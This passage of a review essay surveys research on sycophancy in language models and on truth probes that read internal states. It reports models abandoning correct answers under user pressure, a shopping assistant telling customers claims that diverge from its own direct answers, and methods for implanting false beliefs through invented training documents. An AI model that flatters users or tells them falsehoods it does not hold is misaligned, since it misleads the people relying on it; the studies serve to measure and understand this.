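The index can't be computed for a model that claims every product has the feature, because y never varies and the correlation is undefined. Yet such a model shows the most extreme form of indifference. A low index also doesn't show that a state tracks the truth, because the index doesn't compare claims with the facts. A model that believes a false guidebook and repeats it scores 0.

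The index shows that the trained model's answers to a direct question diverged from its claims to a customer about the same product. It doesn't compare a report with an internal state in the strict sense, because the researchers measured the model's belief by asking it another question, not by reading its activations with a probe. That question offered only "yes" and "no" as answers, even when the table left the feature unspecified. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

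### Changing the user's opinion

Other experiments keep the fact the same and change what the user believes. They resemble the mirror-image test, except that the opinion is the user's rather than that of the raters who trained the model.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 open-weight models about 42,600 factual questions. Each model answered with no opinion in the prompt, with a user suggesting the right answer and with a user suggesting a wrong one. Averaged over models and topics, their answers changed as follows:

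| Model's answer without an opinion | User suggests the right answer | User suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 4.5% became wrong | 19.5% became wrong |
| Wrong | 52.8% became right | 9.6% became right |

The 4.5% is a useful baseline because it counts cases where the models dropped a right answer even though the user agreed with it. Some answers evidently change just because the prompt has an extra sentence. The models dropped right answers about four times as often when the user suggested a wrong one.

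A model shouldn't ignore users altogether, since what they say is also evidence. On average, models accepted correct suggestions much more often than wrong ones, but this difference disappeared on the hardest geography questions. On the easiest, models gave up 10.7% of their right answers for a wrong suggestion and 63.7% of their wrong answers for a right one. On the hardest, which none of three reference models could answer, the figures were 43.2% and 43.3%.

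The wording of the suggestion also affected accuracy. When the user wrote "we think" and asked what "we" thought, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 57% to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert cut it by 16 percentage points. Whether the user claimed expertise made very little difference. Seo and colleagues point out that "we" may change the task, because the model could read it as a request to continue a scenario in which it already holds the opinion.

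Some of the errors are also debatable. The questions on which models most readily gave up a right answer often ask for a category, such as what sort of creature a water moccasin is. The suggestion counted as wrong was sometimes only a broader or narrower category than the expected answer. A model that switches from "snake" to "reptile", for example, still gives a true answer.

### The same change of answer for different reasons

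Even the most capable models can be sycophantic. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment replayed conversations in which a model had already answered a question, with and without one line of disagreement from the user. The two versions were otherwise identical, so comparing the model's responses shows the effect of that line.

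On 240 moral questions, GPT-5 mini was 38 percentage points more likely to change its answer when the user was fairly confident of the opposite view. The increase was 26 points for Claude Sonnet 5, 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and zero for Opus 5.

The models ranked quite differently when the user mildly disputed the answer without giving a view. GPT-5 mini then moved by only 5 points, while Sonnet 4.6 moved by 15 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 22. Across ten of the models, how far a model gave in to opinions was almost unrelated to how far it gave in to challenges. An older experiment cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average, but a figure like that is little help in predicting how the same models would respond to a stated opinion.

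Moral questions have no agreed answer key, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. The models had to follow two counters through a series of steps and say whether one of them ended above a threshold. With the confident opinion added, Haiku 4.5 changed its answer almost always, 68 to 75 points more often than without it. The increase was 46 points for Sonnet 5. The opinion had little effect on GPT-5 mini, although that model was easily swayed on moral questions.

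The arithmetic results also show why a count of changed answers can mislead. Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones, by 51 points under the confident opinion. It wrote out its working in only 15% of replies when there was no disagreement, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite forms of disagreement. Most replies under those four forms reached the right answer. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 points. When it replied to the confident opinion without visible working, it changed its answer 98% of the time.

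Both models respond to the user's opinion, but Sonnet 4.6 responds by redoing the sum, so its new answer depends on the numbers. In Nozick's terms, it has switched to a better method. A tester who treats its first and second answers as products of one method would penalise Sonnet 4.6 for correcting itself.

The better method can still fail. When the researchers put worked solutions into Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer, a flawed solution made the model more likely to keep its wrong conclusion after a user disputed it. Even so, under two forms of challenge, the model corrected the flawed solution in 57% and 38% of replies and abandoned a correct one in only 6% and 4%.

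### Whether preference training is to blame

A model that defers to users may not have learned to do so from its raters. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models at each stage of training, using three benchmarks. Most of the sycophancy was already present after instruction tuning, the stage before preference training in which a model learns from example answers. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine model-benchmark comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

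One benchmark measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when a user objects. The rate for OLMo 3 was 78% after pretraining, 61% after instruction tuning, 64% after preference training and 68% after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. Rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will keep them when challenged.

These results are compatible with the shopping experiment. Shapira and colleagues prove that light preference training makes a model agree more with false beliefs if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher, on average, than correcting ones, and agree less if it scores correcting answers higher. They trace rewards that favour agreement to raters who prefer it, and they found such rewards on a substantial share of prompts in their experiments. The simulated shopper was an extreme case because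 it had no way to check the good news it was rewarding. Better-informed raters could make the same kind of model agree less with false beliefs.

Finding that a model follows its users doesn't show that it follows its raters. It also doesn't show whether the model's activations still encode the right answer when it gives in to a user.

### A certificate of support

Most of these experiments need an answer key. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a test for questions that lack one, such as whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn. They cite Nozick's sensitivity condition and Sosa's safety condition as inspiration, along with Keith DeRose's idea that someone's epistemic position is stronger if their belief still matches the truth in more distant possibilities. Models suit this kind of test because a tester can put each version of a question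 in a separate session, whereas a person would remember the earlier versions.

The test starts with a model's choice between two options, then varies the question in four tiers. The result is a "reliance certificate", which depends on where the model first reverses its choice:

| Tier | What changes | Category if the first reversal comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the model answers the same question ten more times | No warrant |
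| 1 | The wording, for example the order of the options, or "worse" for "better" | No warrant |
| 2 | The context becomes narrower, for example HR managers instead of managers | Conditional warrant |
| 3 | The context becomes broader or shifts, for example to all employees | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that survives every tier has strong warrant. "Warrant" here means the range of situations in which the recommendation has support.

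Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 questions with seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol had no warrant for 25 of its recommendations and strong warrant for 36. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had no warrant for 81. The certificates also revealed instability that the models' stated confidence did not reflect. Two models reported 100% confidence when asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both reversed their choice when the question was repeated or reworded.

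The certificate is closer to safety than to sensitivity, but it does not check for truth. Safety requires that a state is not false in nearby cases, whereas the certificate requires only that the recommendation stays the same. The two are equivalent only if the recommendation was right to begin with and remains right in the new contexts. No tier deliberately makes the recommendation wrong to see whether the model drops it, as Nozick's third condition would require. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for everything. The model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions was stubborn in this way.

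They checked the certificates against expert judgement and against public opinion. The expert check used 40 questions that experts had written or reviewed, each with an expected category. The share of questions on which the certificate matched that category exactly ranged from 30% with GPT-4.1 nano to 60% with GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, certificates were stronger where the experts expected them to be.

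For the second check, 20 to 22 people answered each of the 100 original questions. If n₁ people chose one option and n₂ the other, the consensus was

|n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂),

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Recommendations with stronger certificates tended to be on questions where people agreed more. The rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the models, but only 0.15, which could be chance, for Llama 3.1 8B.

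This correlation can't show that the certificates track the truth. The formula ignores which option people chose, so a model could recommend the opposite of what everyone thought and still improve the correlation. People can also disagree about a question that has a correct answer. They split 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, though coal's impact is plainly greater. A model that firmly recommended the right answer would look overconfident by this measure.

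Counting only agreement with the majority wouldn't solve the problem. A model that simulated public opinion would give steady answers where people agree and less steady ones where they are divided. A truthful model might show a similar pattern, because people tend to agree when the answer is obvious. To tell the two apart, a tester would need questions that nearly everyone gets wrong. On those questions, the simulator could have strong warrant for the popular mistake and the truthful model for the right answer, and the consensus formula would favour both equally.

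## What measurements of internal states show

A model that gives a customer a false answer may still encode the true one in its activations. Liang and colleagues found a difference between what their shopping assistant told customers and what it answered when asked directly, but both were outputs. Researchers use a truth probe to look for the true answer in the activations.

### How a truth probe works

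Researchers begin with statements whose truth nobody disputes and label each one true or false. They run every statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the end of the sentence, where the model has processed all of it. Each record is a list of several thousand numbers, h. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

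probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w is the list of weights. Suppose a model had only two activations, 2 and 1, and the probe had weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The total would be 1.5, and the probe would give the statement an 82% chance of being true. To train the probe, researchers adjust w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The model itself stays the same. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, often called a truth direction.

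Researchers then test the probe on new statements and report its AUC, the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe might score well by learning the subject from its own training examples instead of using information from the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked for this by replacing a Llama model's weights with random numbers. The AUC of their four probes fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the information had come from the model's training.

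A high AUC shows only that activations covary with labels over a chosen set of statements. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, raters endorsed 95% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. A probe that detected only rater opinion would have an AUC of 0.95 on those claims. If the raters had written the labels, that probe would score 1, and a probe that detected the facts would score 0.95.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, raise another problem with the labels. People assign them from their own knowledge, which may differ from what a model has learned. For example, the city of Bissau isn't in Congo, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training may encode nothing about where it is. A probe with only two outputs would still classify the claim that Bissau is in Congo as true or false.

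Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that classifies claims as true, false or neither, and trained it partly on claims about invented places, such as the city of Staakess in Marbate. Across 16 models, they found a signal for "neither" distinct from the signals for true and false. The usual true/false probes did not transfer reliably to new data and sometimes did worse than asking the model.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

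Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain what more than accuracy they would want before calling an internal state belief-like. They set four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings are logically consistent, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning does not change the reading.
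- Uniformity: the same way of reading the activations works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, in working out what to output.

A probe's accuracy also measures only how internal states covary with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a test set needs settled, unambiguous facts, and on such facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being accepted by scientists or being both true and believed by most Westerners. They had already seen one published probe fail for a simpler reason, which was that its training set included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones. When they added negated sentences about common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

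Testing for coherence rules out some probes that track something other than truth, but a probe that tracks popular opinion can still pass, because popular opinion can be coherent too. A guidebook that wrongly lists a museum as shut on Mondays is consistent if it also says that the museum isn't open then. Negating a sentence changes the claim but not the museum's hours, so a probe can score "the museum is shut" as true and "the museum is not shut" as false whatever the hours are.

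If a state were uniform across subjects, that would help a tester apply a probe trained where the raters are right to subjects where they are wrong. But a state that follows opinion on every subject is also uniform, so uniformity alone doesn't show that a state tracks truth.

Use is the only one of the four standards that directly concerns counterfactual dependence. It requires the output to depend on the state, whereas sensitivity requires the state to depend on the fact. A state that followed the judgments of well-informed raters could therefore meet all four standards even if it were not sensitive to the fact.

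In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model some premises and a conclusion, then shifted the activations for the premises along the truth direction towards "false". The probe's probability for conclusions supported by those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and its probability for contradicted conclusions rose. The reading for one claim therefore depended partly on the reading for another. The experiment does not show what the readings for the premises depended on.

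### Typing errors, translations and negations

Rewording a claim is the easiest way to produce a nearby case. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements from four benchmarks in five ways. They added typing errors or stray punctuation, negated the statements, changed the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They tested ten models and trained new probes on each altered set. If a new probe did badly, it was probably because the activations no longer separated true from false, rather than because the probe had been trained on the wrong kind of sentence.

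The probes did well on unaltered statements, with AUCs for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters ranging from 0.75 on the hardest benchmark to 0.98 on the easiest. The AUC fell as the statements became less like ordinary text. Haller and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log(probability) over the tokens in a statement. If the model gave every token in a statement a probability of one in ten, the statement would have a perplexity of 10.

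They summarised each decline as the slope of AUC against perplexity, with a more negative slope meaning a faster decline. These are the slopes for a non-linear probe on three of the models:

| Model | Simple true-or-false statements | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | OpenBookQA (some reasoning needed) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
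| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

The slopes are best used for ranking. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't be below −1, so they don't convert directly into points of AUC. The small Gemma model hardly declined, and its one positive slope is no larger than its standard error.

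The type of alteration also mattered. Negation had no effect on the activation probes, but it lowered the AUC of a method based on the model's output probabilities when it is asked whether a statement is correct. Translation reduced performance more than the small change in perplexity would predict.

The slope was no closer to zero on questions the model could answer. On MMLU questions that the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered correctly, the slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all the questions. The model answered 86% of questions correctly in both sociology and high-school world history, but the slope was −0.57 for sociology and −2.04 for history. Length may explain part of that difference, since the history questions were more than ten times as long.

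These results bear on safety, which requires that a state is not false in nearby cases. Suppose a probe scores "the museum is shut on Mondays" as true and the same sentence with two typing errors as false. If the probe is reading the state correctly and the misspelled version counts as a nearby case, the state is unsafe, because it is false for one of the two wordings whatever the museum's hours are.

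Stability across wordings is much weaker than safety, though. Changing the wording doesn't change the museum, the guidebook or the raters, so a model that had learned a false closing day could have the same false state in every wording and pass the test perfectly.

A fall in AUC is also weaker evidence than a flip that the safety condition fails. When the activations no longer separate true statements from false ones, the model may have stopped representing either as true, and the safety condition doesn't require a model to have a state about every claim. A two-way probe can't distinguish a false state from a missing one, which is a good reason to add a "neither" output.

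Bao and colleagues report more favourable results. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, succeeded on four for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and succeeded on all six for the instruction-tuned version with 70 billion. The probes also generalised to statements joined by "and" or "or", and to answers to questions.

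"Success" here only means an AUC above 0.5, the score for random guessing. In a practical test, Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter a model's answers to trivia questions. Overall, 55% of the answers were right, compared with 64% of those the probe accepted. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, so it must have accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones.

Haller and colleagues found the largest Llama model the most brittle, while Bao and colleagues found it the most consistent. These findings are compatible because the tests varied different things. Bao and colleagues changed the logic of clean sentences, and Haller and colleagues also found that negation did little harm. A model can handle negation well and still fail to distinguish true sentences from false ones when they are full of stray commas.

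### When a user speaks again

The text around a claim can change a probe's reading of it. Schouten and colleagues put premises before a conclusion in smaller, older models. In one test on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the probe gave conclusions an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. These shifts are reasonable, since premises are evidence. But when the researchers replaced the characters in the premises with random ones, the reading moved about as far as it had with the real premises. Probes trained on examples that included premises did better, but random characters still had roughly half the effect of real premises.

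In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, 200 trivia questions, and it got 81 wrong. Tran trained a probe to separate the right answers from the wrong ones, froze it, and applied it to the answers the model gave after the user's next message.

The model's reports changed mainly when the user named an answer. Asking the question again corrected none of the 81 errors, while disputing the answer and naming the correct one corrected 65. When the user simply stated a wrong answer, the model dropped 77 of its 119 correct answers.

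When the model repeated a wrong answer, the frozen probe's reading rose for 79 of the 80 distinct questions involved, by an average of about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reading should have stayed low if the probe had tracked truth. It also rose when the model switched to the right answer and fell when the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Tran concludes that the probe followed the answer the model kept, not the truth. After users pressed a wrong answer, the probe's AUC on questions outside its training set dropped from 0.85 to 0.65.

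In this experiment, the internal reading changed with the report while the facts stayed the same. The result may be specific to a few models, because on questions the probe had not seen, the rise held up for Qwen2.5-7B and, less strongly, for Llama-3-8B, but not for four others. Tran also found the rise in exploratory analysis, after two preregistered hypotheses had failed. The frozen probe was trained only on first answers, so it may stop measuring truth once a conversation is under way, in which case the model's state might not have changed.

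### Speaking as Darwin

While the user in these conversations held one mistaken opinion at a time, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models role-play characters with the outlook of a whole era. The 15 characters were ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. For each character, they generated 120 false claims that the character would have accepted and 120 false claims on matching topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves.

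A prompt alone made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model identify itself as the character every time. The researchers also tried two kinds of fine-tuning. The lighter one used 300 answers in the character's voice. The deeper one, called character training, used a written description of the character's outlook to train the model's replies, then trained the model further on its own reflections in character. For comparison, they tested a model trained on harmful medical advice that showed "emergent misalignment", in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave worse much more generally.

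The researchers set the probe's scale so that 0 was the average reading for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. To test how committed the model was to a false claim, they had it assert the claim and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also checked whether the model relied on the claim when answering a related question.

| Training | Rise in the internal reading | Claims the model defended | Related answers that relied on the claim |
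|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The figures in the last row aren't strictly comparable because they don't all cover the same falsehoods. The internal reading is for claims such as denials of historical atrocities, while the other two figures cover a wider range of claims.

After the lighter fine-tuning, the model gave its identity in character 98% of the time, but its internal state hardly changed. When it spoke as Darwin, its activations still placed Darwin's errors closer to false than to true. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a report changing without the internal state. The deeper character training changed both, and it also raised by 37.5 percentage points the rate at which the model denied modern truths that the character's era had rejected.

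The probe readings were loosely related to the model's behaviour. After the lighter fine-tuning, the model defended about 27% of claims whose reading was one standard deviation above average, and about 7% of those one standard deviation below. This is some evidence that the probe measured something the model relied on.

### Documents from a false world

A role-play prompt tells the model whose opinions to voice, whereas other researchers have trained models on documents that present a falsehood as fact. *The Geometry of Truth* and similar work supplied the standard truth probes, and *Believe It or Not* (2025) applied probes of this kind to falsehoods that researchers had implanted through invented documents or through the prompt. With both methods, the probes tended to classify the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. The models' internal states, as well as their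 answers, seemed to change.

*Believe It or Not* then used a harder test, adversarial probing, which searches for a single direction that marks the implanted claims as false while still marking ordinary true statements as true. The search found one for most of the implanted claims, so the activations still distinguished them from genuine knowledge. But it failed for the most plausible claims implanted through documents.

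The adversarial probe works only because the tester already knows which claims are false. It shows that some difference remains in the activations, but she could not have used it to find a falsehood she didn't already know about. The difference might also reflect how the model learned the claim rather than whether the claim is true.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) came closer to comparing the same model in several possible worlds. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,400 invented documents. The sets described the same tasks and settings but gave users of AI chatbots different motives: helping others, exploiting others, advancing themselves legitimately, or just getting the task done. For example, researchers in one set use a chatbot to make findings accessible to peers and practitioners, while those in another use it to leave out contrary evidence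 and mislead funders.

Each copy's reports moved towards the motives in its own documents, and the exploitation copy's reports did so even when its documents made up only 1% of the training text. The copies' estimates of users' motives still differed after they received a message that their training had included false information. The researchers measured internal states with a probe trained on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish translations. In each copy, the probe scored that copy's own account of users as more true than the other three accounts, and negating the claims reversed the pattern, as it should.

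Real users' motives stayed the same throughout, so the reports and internal states followed the text rather than the motives. This is good evidence that text can shape an internal state. The fixed-opinion test requires that if the fact is to reach the model other than through its raters. The result is also evidence that the state will follow false text. The claims were about people's motives, and the original model may have had no firm view on those, so the result may not carry over to a well-documented fact such as the capital of France.

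### True or only widely believed

To find out whether a probe detects truth or common opinion, researchers need claims on which the two differ. Among the studies here, Sturgeon and colleagues came closest to this by training a second probe to separate false claims that people in a character's era accepted from false claims that they rejected. Since all of these claims are false, the second probe could not have used truth to tell them apart.

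They then measured the cosine of the angle between its direction and the truth direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was −0.003, so the truth probe was not just detecting what people of the period would have said.

This is better evidence against the probe tracking past opinion than against it tracking present opinion. The truth probe learned from statements on which modern people agree, and they reject the aether just as physicists do. A probe that detected modern opinion would also give Darwin's errors a low score. Almost any two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would also have a cosine near zero. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their own probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts.

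A tester could separate truth from present opinion by using claims that most people now get wrong. TruthfulQA contains questions about such misconceptions, and Haller and colleagues found that probes could separate true from false answers to them. But they trained those probes on correct labels for the same kind of question. Their result shows that the activations contain information about which answers are correct, but it doesn't show that a truth direction learned from undisputed facts would track the facts when popular opinion is wrong.

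None of these studies varies a fact, keeps rater opinion the same during preference training, and then measures the internal state. A tester could do this with retrained copies like those described earlier, using an invented museum so that no other text about it exists. One copy would learn from visitors' accounts in which the museum is open on Mondays, and the other from accounts in which it is shut. Raters who believe it is shut would then score both copies' answers during preference training.

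Suppose both copies end up answering "shut". If the probe still reads "open" in the first copy and "shut" in the second, the internal state passes the fixed-opinion test but the report fails it. If the probe reads "shut" in both, the tester would need readings from before preference training to tell whether the raters changed the first copy's internal state or the visitors' accounts never affected it.

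She would also have to choose the probe's training examples carefully. If the raters were right about every museum in them, the probe could learn to detect the raters' opinion instead of the hours. She would need to include museums that the raters wrongly believe are shut and others they wrongly believe are open. She could then train one probe to detect the hours and another to detect the raters' opinion. Both might succeed, because a model can encode both what is true and what people think. If they did, she would have to edit the activations along each probe's direction and see which edit changes the model's answer.
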